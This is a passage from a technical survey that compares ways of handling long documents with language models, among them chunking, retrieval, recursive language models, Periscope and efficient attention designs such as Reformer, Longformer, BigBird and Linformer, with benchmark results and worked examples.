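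Splitting affects question answering differently from label assignment. *ChunkRank* (2026) compares two ways of using Claude Haiku 4.5, whose 200,000-token window could hold every document in the test. The first gives the model the whole document. The second splits the document into 256-token pieces, asks the question of each piece, and takes the first answer that is not blank. On two sets of questions that mostly depend on a single fact, splitting scored slightly higher, with 36% correct against 35% on one set and 59% against 57% on the other. On questions that combine facts from different passages, splitting scored 34.6%, against 55.1% for the whole document.

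Part of that loss may come from the rule for choosing an answer, because a program that accepts the first answer it gets never combines two partial ones. A better rule would still need a way to detect when a fact from one piece, useless by itself, completes a partial answer from another.

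## The case for letting the model search the document

Splitting a document determines in advance which passages a model will see together. A program that searches the document can choose the passages after it has the question, so most of the text never has to enter the context window.

### Retrieval

Retrieval means searching a text for passages relevant to a question and giving the model only those. The usual method cuts the text into chunks and runs each one through an embedding model, a network that gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors. It embeds the question the same way, ranks the chunks by how closely their vectors align with the question's vector, and puts the top few in the prompt.

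A perfect search would work better than reading the whole document, at least for some models. In *Beyond Chunking*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, questions about research papers from the QASPER test set. The model had an F-score of 48.81 out of 100 when its prompt contained the whole paper (4,170 words on average), and 50.71 when it contained only the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence (129 words on average).

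Real searches have no annotators to rely on. Eltahir, Obayd and colleagues (2026), in *Periscope*, compared ordinary retrieval with full reading on LongBench v2, a set of 503 four-option questions about very long texts. For 298 of the questions, the text fit in a window of 131,000 tokens. On these, the open model Qwen3.5-27B answered about 54% correctly when it read everything and 42% when it read only the chunks most similar to the question, up to 8,500 tokens in total. A smaller version of the model scored 40% with full reading and 36% with retrieval. The larger model lost more from retrieval, presumably because it could make better use of the rest of the text. Earlier comparisons had conflicting results. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) sums them up as favoring long inputs when resources permit and retrieval when cost matters.

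*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) points to one cause of the loss. In tests on questions that combine two to four facts from news articles, retrieval found at least one relevant chunk far more reliably than it found all of them. This is likely because the chances multiply. If a search has an independent 80% chance of finding each needed chunk, it finds all four only 41% of the time. The paper's scores for final answers are harder to interpret, because full reading started from a small collection guaranteed to contain the right articles, while retrieval had to search all 609.

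Banerjee and colleagues also found that chunks lose information about the document they came from. A question about "the method of Smith et al." is hard to match with a paragraph that describes the method without naming Smith. The magazine article about the factory has the same problem. A search for "Who signed the report?" will easily find "She had signed the report herself", but it may miss the paragraph that introduces Ruth Okafor, which contains nothing about signing.

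Chen and colleagues try to reduce such losses by using rhetorical structure theory, which describes a text as a tree of passages joined by relations such as contrast or elaboration. A parser builds the tree with sentences as its leaves, and a language model writes a summary at the branching points. The program then compares the question with every sentence and summary. When a summary ranks high, the program takes up to five of the best sentences below it, so a sentence can enter the prompt because of the passage it belongs to.

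On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about texts of around 5,000 words, GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.05% with 400 words from fixed chunks and 73.54% with 400 words from this method. A tree built by repeatedly halving the text scored 72.00%, so the discourse relations account for about 1.5 of the 2.5 points gained. On QASPER, the method's 400 words still missed about a quarter of the annotated evidence.

### Recursive language models

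In the methods above, a ranking formula picks the passages and the model reads whatever it gets. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model run the search itself by writing programs:

1. The software stores the document as a variable in a Python programming environment. The model receives the question, the length of the text and instructions for accessing it, but not the text.
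2. The model writes code to inspect the variable, for example by printing the first page, searching for a word or splitting the text at its headings.
3. The software runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of what it printed. Full results stay in variables, so they don't fill the window.
4. The code can also send a piece of the text, with a question about it, to another copy of the model or to a cheaper one. Each such sub-call starts with an empty window, and a loop can make one for every piece of the document.
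5. The model repeats these steps until it marks a piece of text or a variable as its final answer.

In one of their examples, GPT-5, which has a window of 272,000 tokens, has to answer a question using 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. The question asks who won the beauty pageant at the thirteenth anniversary of a town festival named after a vegetable stew made with fish, but it names neither the festival nor the stew.

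GPT-5 began with a keyword search that took 0.16 seconds. Its search terms included "festival" and "beauty pageant", but also "dinengdeng", a Filipino stew, and "La Union", a Philippine province, neither of which appears in the question. GPT-5 sent a promising article from the results to a sub-call, which returned the name Maria Dalmacio. Another sub-call confirmed that the article was about the thirteenth year and the Miss Agoo 2017 pageant, and a last one removed the winner's middle name. The answer was correct and cost eight cents. But GPT-5 found the article so quickly because it could guess the dish from memory, and a model that couldn't do this would have had to search with much vaguer terms.

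Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four main tasks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program files. BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions like the one about the stew, each with 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires classifying and counting nearly all the entries in a list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires finding every pair of users whose entries meet some condition. The table shows scores out of 100 for GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini handling the sub-calls. At depth 1, sub-calls go to an ordinary model. At greater depths, a sub-call can have its own programming environment and make further sub-calls.

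| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per question | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Whole text in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with keyword search | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Repeated summarizing | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
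| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The gain over plain GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus means little, since the documents could not fit in GPT-5's window. A better comparison is OpenCode, an ordinary programming agent that, with the text in a file, did slightly better than the depth-1 system on both CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. On tasks that mainly require finding things, most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the text outside the window, and recursion seems to add little. Sub-calls help much more on the two OOLONG tasks, where they raised the recursive system's scores from 36.0 to 56.0 and from 43.9 to 58.0.

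A depth-1 run on BrowseComp-Plus cost $0.99 on average. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5-mini would need $1.50 to $2.75 just to read the documents once. On OOLONG, where the text fits in the context window, recursion cost $0.43 per question, compared with $0.14 for plain GPT-5. Costs varied widely because a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer. The system was also slow because it made its sub-calls one after another.

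Some failures come from poor control of the procedure. On one OOLONG-Pairs question, the open model Qwen3-Coder assembled an answer in a variable, redid the work five times, and then gave a different answer, which was wrong. It also tended to make thousands of sub-calls for simple tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, lacked the programming skill to use the environment well, but training on 1,000 successful runs raised its scores by a median of 28%.

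Greater depth helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, but Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues blame its frequent syntax errors, which deeper recursion passes on to the sub-calls. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove that, if models made no mistakes, recursion to a fixed depth could solve no more than a model that keeps summarizing its own context, while unlimited depth could solve far harder problems.

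*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other open models and found mixed results. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6 without recursion to 60.0 with it, while DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0.0 to 42.1. The zero is misleading because Wang found in an early run that DeepSeek worked out the answers but did not put them in the required format. On a simple search for one hidden fact, both models scored 100 without recursion and 85 to 90 with it, and DeepSeek's time per question rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. Wang ran only 20 questions per condition, once each, on texts of at most 65,536 tokens. The results suggest that recursion can hurt a model that already handles the text well.

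### Periscope

A recursive model can miss a passage because it never searches that part of the document. Periscope, the method that Eltahir and colleagues propose, avoids this by having the model read every passage twice, in short pieces. It cuts the text into N chunks of c tokens and lays them out in reading order on a square grid with K rows and K columns, where K is √N rounded up. Each row is a local span of K consecutive chunks, and each column is a strided span that takes every Kth chunk and so samples the whole text. The model answers the same multiple-choice question for each row and each column, 2K times in all.

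Every question has an extra option, "Unsure". For a given span, the score of an option y is

log p(y) − log p(Unsure)

where p is the probability that the model gives each answer. A span without evidence should make "Unsure" likely and give every real option a low score. The total for an option is its best score in any row plus its best score in any column.

The 107,000-token novel from the earlier sections splits into 214 chunks of 500 tokens, so K is 15 and each span holds at most 7,500 tokens. Suppose the question is who wrote the letter that the servant finds, and the answer is in chunk 100, which is in row 7 and column 10. The probabilities here are invented. When the model reads row 7, it gives the right name 60% and "Unsure" 5%, for a score of log(0.60/0.05) = 2.48. When it reads column 10, where the passage sits among unrelated fragments, it gives the right name 40% and "Unsure" 20%,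 for a score of 0.69. The total is 3.17. A wrong name might get 20% against 40% for "Unsure" in its best row and 30% against 30% in its best column, for a total of −0.69.

The program can return the option with the highest total. Alternatively, it can score each chunk by adding the scores of its row and column, give the model the 15 best chunks to read together, and use the answer from that reading. Eltahir and colleagues call this version the selected read.

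A span of K chunks, each c tokens long, has to fit in a window of W tokens, so K can be at most W/c. The grid then holds at most (W/c)² chunks, or W²/c tokens. With 500-token chunks, a window of 8,192 tokens can cover a text of about 134,000 tokens, which is enough for the novel. A window of 32,000 tokens can cover about 2 million.

Periscope also takes less time and memory on long texts. On one graphics processor, it processed a million tokens in 108 seconds, compared with 457 seconds for a single pass, although it was slightly slower than a single pass at 131,000 tokens. The longest text in LongBench v2 has 4.5 million tokens. For a single pass over that text, the 27B model would need 296 gigabytes for its KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, compared with 3.1 gigabytes for one Periscope span.

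The table compares accuracy in percent. In the single read, the model reads as much of the text as fits in its window, and the figure is for the window size that worked best. InfiniteBench has 229 four-option questions about whole novels.

| Test and model | Single read | Retrieval by similarity | Periscope, selected read |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, Qwen3.5-4B | 41.9 | 35.8 | 41.9 |
| LongBench v2, Qwen3.5-27B | 55.9 | 45.5 | 52.7 |
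| LongBench v2, Gemma 4 26B | 42.9 | – | 43.7 |
| InfiniteBench, Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3 | – | 82.1 |

Periscope clearly beats ordinary retrieval and roughly matches a single read. Its lead over a single read on InfiniteBench comes from novels too long for the 131,000-token window. On those it scored 84.0 against 70.0, but the single read covered only the beginning of each novel. When the whole novel fit, the single read scored 82.3 and Periscope 78.5.

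Periscope does worst when the evidence is spread across several documents. On those questions in LongBench v2, the 27B model scored 44.8 with the selected read and 53.6 with a single read. The grid helps explain this. In the novel, two chunks from different rows have only about a one-in-fifteen chance of sharing a column, so most pairs of distant passages never appear in the same span. The final reading can bring them together only if each chunk scored well on its own.

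The method also works only for choices from a fixed list, such as four options or "relevant" and "not relevant", so it can't write a summary. It is unsuitable for counting even when the possible answers are listed, because taking the best score assumes that a single span can establish the answer.

### Questions that need every passage

One objection to searching is that a reader has to know what to look for before reading the text. The problem is clear in questions that require counting or comparing across a whole collection, because every passage is relevant to them. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) gives the example of a collection of CVs and the question "Who is the youngest candidate?" A correct answer requires every CV, and retrieval that returns the ten most similar chunks can't provide them all if there are 200 candidates.

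Longer searches do not necessarily help. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) describes a system asked to count the papers in a collection that apply to the legal domain. It missed one whose wording differed too much from the question's. Allowing more steps did not help, because the system stopped searching once it had found some evidence. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) identifies the same weakness in finding the largest or smallest values and in sorting.

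The objection is weaker against recursive models, because a program can loop over every passage without knowing which ones matter. On one OOLONG-Pairs question, Qwen3-Coder used sub-calls to classify almost 800 short questions. It then wrote ordinary code to find the 131 users who met the condition and list all 8,515 pairs of them, which code can do without error if the labels are right. The method worked, although this was the run in which the model later discarded its answer. Plain GPT-5 scored almost zero on these tasks, even though the text filled only an eighth of its window.

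A model can still leave part of a document unread. On an OOLONG question about which of two categories was more common among 3,182 entries, Qwen3-Coder wrote a loop that stopped after about 1,000. Its answer was correct, but such a sample would not be enough for an exact count.

There is also evidence that hiding the rest of the text can help a model learn. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1). One kind of model wrote all its steps in a single growing text that it could see in full. The other kind, the recursive model, opened an empty context for each inner expression and passed back only the result. Both were almost perfect on calculations as long as those in training. On calculations 2 to 2.5 times as long as the training limit, the recursive model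 got 98.6% right and the single-text model got 10.6%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts. In one test, they arranged the training examples so that a value elsewhere in the text always matched the answer. When the two no longer matched, the model with everything in its context copied the value 92.7% of the time and got 7.0% right. The recursive model did not have the value in its context while working out the answer, and got 87.3% right.

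These were small models trained from scratch, with no programming environment and no documents. More importantly, an expression such as square(4) has the same value wherever it appears, so a model can evaluate it without the surrounding text. Each entry in OOLONG can also be classified by itself. But chapters of a novel often depend on each other, so separate sub-calls on chapters 3 and 28 would probably miss the contradiction about the servant who cannot read.

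A program could compare every chunk with every other chunk. The novel's 31 chunks of 3,500 tokens make 465 pairs, and checking them all means reading each chunk 30 times, or 3.2 million tokens. Even then, the program would find only contradictions that show up when two chunks are side by side. If a third passage mentions that the servant has since learned to read, the program would wrongly report a contradiction.

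## The case for cheaper attention: Reformer, Longformer and their relatives

Splitting a document and searching it both leave attention unchanged and limit how much text the model processes at once. Efficient attention methods put the whole document into one input and compare fewer pairs of tokens, or approximate the comparison, so computation grows more slowly than the square of the input's length.

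Most well-known efficient attention designs date from 2020. *Efficient Transformers* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) counted nearly a dozen proposed within six months. Reformer, Longformer, BigBird, Linformer and Performer cover the main ideas.

### Why most comparisons might be unnecessary

The argument for skipping comparisons is that softmax turns modest differences between scores into large differences between weights. A key that scores 10 points above another gets about 22,000 times its weight. Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya (2020), in *Reformer*, reason that each query therefore needs only its closest keys, perhaps 32 or 64 out of 65,536. The other keys would add almost nothing to the weighted average.

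This argument gets weaker as texts get longer. Suppose one key scores 10 points above all the others, which have equal scores. In a text of 512 tokens it gets 98% of the weight, but in a text of 65,536 tokens it gets only 25%, because the weights of the other 65,535 tokens add up. A few keys therefore need a larger lead to dominate a long text than a short one. Kitaev and colleagues describe real attention weights as typically sparse, with most close to zero, which would make the approach workable.

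The model has to find the important keys without first computing every score. Reformer selects tokens with similar vectors. Longformer and BigBird fix in advance which positions to compare, whatever the text contains. Linformer and Performer approximate the result of comparing everything, rather than selecting keys.

### How Reformer groups similar tokens

Reformer uses locality-sensitive hashing, a technique that assigns vectors to groups, called buckets, so that similar vectors usually land in the same bucket. An attention head then works as follows:

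1. It computes a single vector for each token to serve as both query and key, and scales the key to length 1. With separate queries and keys, a bucket could contain many queries and no keys at all.
2. It assigns each vector x to a bucket with the formula h(x) = argmax([xR; −xR]). For b buckets, R is a matrix of random numbers with b/2 columns. Multiplying x by R gives b/2 numbers, and adding the negative of each makes b. The position of the largest number in this list is the bucket.
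3. It sorts the tokens by bucket, and within each bucket by their order in the text.
4. It cuts the sorted list into chunks of equal size and compares each query with the keys in its own chunk and in the chunk before it. It then gives zero weight to keys from other buckets and, in a generator, to keys from later in the text.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new random matrices and combines the results.

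Because a token's query and key share one vector, its query nearly always matches its own key best. Reformer therefore stops a token from attending to itself unless it has no other valid key, as with the first token in a text.

An example with invented numbers shows how the hash works. Each vector has two entries, there are four buckets, and R has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

| Vector x | xR | List of four numbers | Bucket |
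|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28) | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.80, −0.60, −0.80, 0.60 | 1 |
| (0.80, 0.60) | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.96, −0.28, −0.96, 0.28 | 1 |
| (−0.60, 0.80) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28, 0.96, −0.28, −0.96 | 2 |

The first two vectors point in nearly the same direction and share a bucket. The third points in a different direction and has its own bucket. The method saves computation by assigning buckets without comparing the vectors with each other.

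For example, a text of 65,536 tokens divided into 1,024 buckets has an average of 64 tokens per bucket. Kitaev and colleagues set the chunk size to twice the average bucket size, which here gives 512 chunks of 128 tokens. A query's own chunk and the one before it contain 256 keys. Any bucket of up to 128 tokens fits within that range, but some members of a larger bucket may fall outside it.

Two similar tokens can land in different buckets by chance, but repeated hashing makes this less likely. If a pair has a 60% chance of sharing a bucket in each round, and the rounds are independent, the chance that the pair never shares a bucket is 40% after one round, 2.6% after four and less than 0.1% after eight. With 256 keys per round, eight rounds let each query attend to at most 2,048 different keys.

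| Method | Keys per query | Scores per head, before masking |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |
| Reformer, one round | 256 | 16.8 million |
| Reformer, four rounds | up to 1,024 | 67 million |
| Reformer, eight rounds | up to 2,048 | 134 million |

One round on 65,536 tokens takes as many scores as full attention on 4,096. Eight rounds take a thirty-second of the full number.

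Hashing also takes computation, however. With 1,024 buckets, R has 512 columns, so hashing a token takes as much work as computing 512 scores, twice as many as the token needs for attention in that round. If the number of buckets grew with the length of the text, this work would become quadratic too. A program can avoid this by combining two hashes of 32 buckets each, which also give 1,024 combinations but need only 32 columns in total.

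*Linformer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) objects that Reformer saves time only on inputs longer than 2,048 tokens. That fits the count for eight rounds, since a query in a 2,048-token text has at most 2,048 keys even with full attention.

Unlike splitting, hashing does not depend on distance. In the magazine article about the factory, "she" and "Ruth Okafor" are 2,700 tokens apart, but they can share a bucket as easily as two neighboring words, provided the model has learned to give them similar vectors. A pair related in some other way, such as a statement and a later event that contradicts it, also needs similar vectors, or Reformer will probably never compare the two.

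### Reversible layers and chunked feed-forward layers

More efficient attention alone would not have made training on long inputs practical, because training software also uses memory to store intermediate results for every layer. Kitaev and colleagues give the example of 65,536 tokens in a 16-layer model whose feed-forward networks expand each token's vector to about 4,000 numbers. Storing these expanded vectors alone would take 16 gigabytes across all the layers.

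Reformer avoids storing them by using reversible layers, which Gomez and colleagues had introduced for image recognition in 2017. An ordinary layer computes y = x + F(x), and in general there is no easy way to recover x from y. A reversible layer keeps two vectors per token, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)
y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

where F is attention and G is the feed-forward network. During training, the software can then work backward from the output:

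x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁)
x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂)

For example, let F square its input and G double it, and start with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. Then y₁ = 3 + 4 = 7 and y₂ = 2 + 14 = 16. Going back, x₂ = 16 − 14 = 2 and x₁ = 7 − 4 = 3. The layer can be reversed even though F cannot (squaring a number loses its sign), because reversing the layer only requires computing F and G again and subtracting their outputs. The software can therefore store just the final layer's output and recompute the rest, which saves memory but takes more computation.

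In this example, the feed-forward network still needs about a gigabyte for one layer. Because the network processes each token separately, Reformer runs it on one piece of the sequence at a time. With 64 pieces of 1,024 tokens, the layer needs about 16 megabytes at once, and the output is unchanged. Unlike splitting a document into chunks, this division does not stop information from moving between pieces, because attention has already moved it before the feed-forward network runs.

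Kitaev and colleagues also noticed that full attention doesn't need to store the complete table of scores, which would fill 16 gigabytes for 65,536 tokens. A program can compute one query's scores, use them, discard them and recompute them later. They used this method for the full-attention models in their experiments. With it, memory use no longer grows quadratically with the number of tokens, though computation still does. Later software for exact attention builds on the same observation.

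### Reformer's results

The first test was a copying task. Each input was a zero, a sequence of 511 symbols drawn from 127 possible symbols, another zero and the same sequence again. To predict the second copy, the model had to look back about 500 positions, so a model restricted to nearby tokens would fail. Kitaev and colleagues trained small one-layer models with different numbers of hashing rounds, then varied that number at test time. The table shows accuracy in percent.

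| Trained with | Tested with full attention | 8 hashes | 4 hashes | 2 hashes | 1 hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 94.8 | 92.5 | 76.9 | 52.5 |
| 4 hashes | 0.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 91.9 |
| 2 hashes | 0.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 86.8 |
| 1 hash | 0.8 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 94.8 | 77.9 |

Hashing works much better when a model is trained with it than when it replaces full attention only at test time. A model trained with hashing can copy sequences almost perfectly, and additional rounds at test time can make up for training with few rounds. But accuracy falls by nearly half when a model trained with full attention is tested with one round of hashing.

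The scores of 0.8% are what a model would get by guessing among 127 symbols. This is odd, because if hashing merely approximated full attention, switching to full attention should have helped. Kitaev and colleagues do not explain the failure. The models may have come to depend on hashing to hide irrelevant keys, or the two settings may have differed in some other way, such as whether a token could attend to itself.

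The next tests used real data. Each ImageNet-64 image has 64 by 64 pixels with three color values per pixel, which makes a sequence of 12,288 values that the model generates one at a time. Three-layer models with eight rounds of hashing almost matched full attention on this task, while fewer rounds did worse. The other test used enwik8, a collection of Wikipedia text that models predict character by character. Kitaev and colleagues cut it into sequences of 65,536 characters, or very roughly 11,000 words. Three-layer models with shared queries and keys learned as well as standard ones, and so did models with reversible layers.

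A reversible model also did well at translating English to German, scoring 27.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 27.3 for the original transformer of the same size. This test did not use hashing because every sentence was shorter than a single 128-token chunk.

Kitaev and colleagues trained Reformers of up to 20 layers, each small enough to fit on a single processor core. A 12-layer model reached 1.19 bits per character on enwik8, and 1.05 after more training and tuning. Fewer bits mean better predictions. They had no full-attention model of that size for comparison, because it would have been too slow and needed too much memory.

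Kitaev and colleagues conclude that Reformer performs on par with the standard transformer. Their evidence is good for reversible layers but weaker for hashing, which they compared directly with full attention only on copying and on images. None of their tests involved answering questions about a long document. Predicting the next character of an encyclopedia article depends mostly on the text just before it, so a model could do this well and still fail to connect a pronoun with a name several pages back.

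### Longformer's windows and global tokens

Tay and colleagues list each design's complexity as its inventors present it. In the table, n is the number of tokens, and the other letters stand for settings that stay fixed as the text grows. Generating text requires a design that can prevent each token from attending to later ones.

| Design | Growth in attention cost | Can generate text |
|---|---|---|
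| Full attention | n² | yes |
| Reformer | n log n | yes |
| Longformer: window w, global tokens g | n(w + g) | yes |
| BigBird: the same, plus r random links | n(w + g + r) | no |
| Linformer: k combined keys | nk | no |
| Performer: m random features | nm | yes |

Longformer (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020), from the Allen Institute for AI, builds on the observation that words depend mostly on their neighbors. It gives each token a sliding attention window of w tokens, half on each side. With w = 512 and an input of 4,096 tokens, a head computes about 2.1 million scores, an eighth as many as full attention. The computation per token is the same as for a BERT-style model with a 512-token limit.

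Unlike chunks, sliding windows have no hard boundaries, so information can travel from window to window as it passes through the layers. In the 12-layer version, each layer can move information 256 tokens in either direction, for a maximum of 3,072. Connecting Ruth Okafor's name to "she" 2,700 tokens away would take 11 layers, with ten tokens in between relaying the name. Full attention can make the connection in any single layer. The first and last tokens of a 4,096-token input are too far apart for the windows to connect them.

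Longformer adds a few global tokens, which attend to every token in the input, and every token attends to them. Information can then pass between any two tokens in two steps. The developer chooses the global tokens to suit the task. For classification, the global token is the special one at the start of the input, whose vector the classifier uses. For question answering, every token of the question is global, so the model can compare the question with the whole document directly. The model still cannot directly compare two distant passages of the document, and information that passes between them through a global token has to share that token's vector with everything else the token collects.

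Beltagy and colleagues built Longformer from RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT that also has a table of 512 positions. They copied the table eight times to fill 4,096 positions, then continued training on long documents. The conversion took little training. Before any further training, the model's error in predicting hidden words was 1.96 bits per character with copied vectors, compared with 10.3 with random vectors for the new positions. After 2,000 training steps, the error fell to 1.75, lower than RoBERTa's 1.85 on 512-token inputs. This supports the earlier point that the limit set by BERT's table of positions could be removed.

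They then compared Longformer with a RoBERTa that read each document in segments and combined the results. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | RoBERTa in segments | Longformer |
|---|---|---|
| WikiHop: combining facts from several documents | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| TriviaQA: trivia questions with Wikipedia pages | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| HotpotQA: combining facts from two paragraphs | 63.5 | 64.4 |
| OntoNotes: coreference | 78.4 | 78.6 |
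| IMDb: sentiment of movie reviews | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| Hyperpartisan: one-sided news | 87.4 | 94.8 |

The gain on Hyperpartisan is the largest, but the collection has only 645 articles. WikiHop is better evidence because its questions require the model to connect documents and the training data doesn't mark the connecting facts. Beltagy and colleagues explain the tiny gain on coreference by noting that two mentions of a person in OntoNotes are usually close together, so a program can link them into chains without comparing distant segments. The test has few cases like Okafor's, so its result is little evidence of how well the model handles them.

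Further tests on WikiHop examined the parts of Longformer's design separately. With less training than in the main result, Longformer scored 73.8 on inputs of 4,096 tokens and 73.1 on 2,048. With full attention over 512 tokens it scored 71.7, so reading more text helped more than comparing every pair of tokens. Longformer normally uses separate learned matrices for global attention, and removing these lowered the score to 72.2. Removing global attention as well lowered it to 65.5, which is worse than RoBERTa in segments. Sliding windows alone were a poor replacement for full attention, at least in a model converted from one that had it.

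Beltagy and colleagues also trained Longformer from scratch to predict enwik8, where it reached 1.00 bits per character, compared with Reformer's 1.05. For this task, they used narrow attention windows in the lower layers and wide ones in the upper layers. Two heads in the upper layers also had gaps in their windows, which let them attend to more distant text without more computation. Gaps hurt performance in the model converted from RoBERTa.

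The main long-document result came from a version of Longformer that writes summaries. It reads up to 16,384 tokens with windowed and global attention, then generates the summary with full attention. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a human. On scientific papers, the model's ROUGE-1 score rose from 44.4 when it read the first 4,096 tokens to 46.6 when it read 16,384. This is good evidence that the model used the later text, because the attention method was the same in both cases. However, ROUGE-1 doesn't measure whether the model understood how the parts of a paper fit together.

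### BigBird's random links

BigBird, from Google, keeps the windows and global tokens and also connects each token to a few others chosen at random. *Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) describes attention as a network in which tokens are points and comparisons are links. Full attention links every pair. A network with only local links has long paths, but a few random links shorten them drastically. In a random network, the number of steps between two points grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

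Such a network is well connected, but any given link is unlikely to exist. If each token in a 4,096-token input had 192 random links, "she" would have about a 5% chance of being linked to a given earlier token. Information about the name would usually have to pass through other tokens again.

Zaheer and colleagues first tested the parts on inputs of 512 tokens, where full attention is practical. The columns show scores for predicting hidden words, answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

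| Attention | Hidden words | SQuAD | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (BERT-base) | 64.2 | 88.5 | 83.4 |
| Random links only | 60.1 | 83.0 | 80.2 |
| Window only | 58.3 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Random links and window | 62.7 | 85.1 | 80.5 |

Random links alone did better than windows alone, but even the two combined fell short of full attention. Zaheer and colleagues concluded that the model also needed global tokens, as Beltagy and colleagues had found.

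They also proved that a model with at least one global token can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another, just as a model with full attention can, so skipping comparisons doesn't make any such task impossible in principle. But the proof allows the model as many layers as it needs and doesn't show that training would find the solution.

A second proof shows that sparse attention can need many more layers than full attention. Full attention can find, for each vector in a list, the vector farthest from it in one layer, because it compares every pair. If the number of links grows only in proportion to the length, up to logarithmic factors, the number of layers must grow almost in proportion to the length too. The proof assumes the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which concerns how fast any program can search for a pair of orthogonal vectors.

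The result applies to every design with so few links, not only to BigBird. It concerns the hardest possible inputs, and ordinary text may be much easier. Still, checking a novel for contradictions is a similar task, because any two passages might conflict.

With inputs of 4,096 tokens, BigBird outscored Longformer on the question-answering tests that both used. The base-size models scored 75.9 against 75.0 on WikiHop and 67.8 against 64.4 on HotpotQA. BigBird's random links may not explain the difference, since Beltagy and colleagues note that its pretraining used 16 times as much computation as Longformer's. BigBird's higher-scoring version also had extra global tokens.

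BigBird's most impressive result was in summarizing patents, using a collection designed so that important content appears throughout each document. Zaheer and colleagues gave Pegasus, an existing summarization model, BigBird's attention for reading the input, and its ROUGE-1 score rose from 52.3 to 60.6. On scientific papers the score rose from 43.9 to 46.6, matching Longformer's summarization version, which read four times as much text.

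### Linformer's combined keys

Linformer, from Facebook, compares every token with a short list of combined keys instead of with the original tokens. The layer multiplies the keys by a learned matrix E and the values by a learned matrix F, each of which turns n rows into k. Attention becomes

softmax(Q(EK)ᵀ / √dₖ) FV

With n = 4,096 and k = 256, each head computes about a million scores, a sixteenth of the full number. Each combined key is a weighted mixture of all 4,096 keys.

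Linformer relies on the table of attention weights being close to low-rank, meaning that combining a few patterns in different proportions can nearly reproduce every row. Wang and colleagues examined these tables in RoBERTa models with 512-token inputs and found that a small share of the patterns carried most of the information, especially in the upper layers. They also give a mathematical proof, but it uses nothing specific to attention, so the measurements are better evidence. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), a mathematical review, calls the assumptions behind Linformer's theory very restrictive.

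Linformer can't reliably single out a token. The weights in E depend on a token's position, not on what the token is, so the layer mixes the keys the same way for every document. If Ruth Okafor's name is mixed with many other words, the query for "she" can give weight to the mixture but not to the name alone. Combining keys across the whole text also mixes later tokens with earlier ones, which is why Linformer can't generate text one token at a time.

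Wang and colleagues tested Linformer's accuracy on sentences, pairs of sentences and movie reviews. With 512-token inputs and k = 256, Linformer averaged 92.1 over four tasks, compared with 92.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same text. These tasks rarely need long inputs, so the result shows that the approximation barely reduces accuracy on short texts.

The only evidence on longer texts comes from predicting hidden words. With k fixed at 256, Linformer predicted about equally well for inputs of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that k doesn't need to grow with the text. But a model that made good use of eight times as much context should have predicted somewhat better, so the result could also mean that Linformer gained little from the extra text.

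Linformer's main long-input result was its speed. With k = 256, it ran 3.2 times as fast as a standard transformer at 4,096 tokens and 18 times as fast at 65,536. Wang and colleagues timed it on randomly generated inputs, which are fair for measuring speed but can't be used to measure accuracy.

### Performer's random features

Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, criticize the other designs for assuming that attention is sparse or low-rank. Performer makes neither assumption and estimates all the weights of full attention without needing the table of pairs.

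The method depends on the order of multiplication. Full attention creates its n × n table of scores before it brings in the values. Multiplying the keys by the values first would create a much smaller table, but softmax prevents this because it has to process each pair's score before the values come in. Performer gets around softmax by replacing each query and key with a list of m positive numbers, called features, whose products estimate the exponential of the score. It uses the identity

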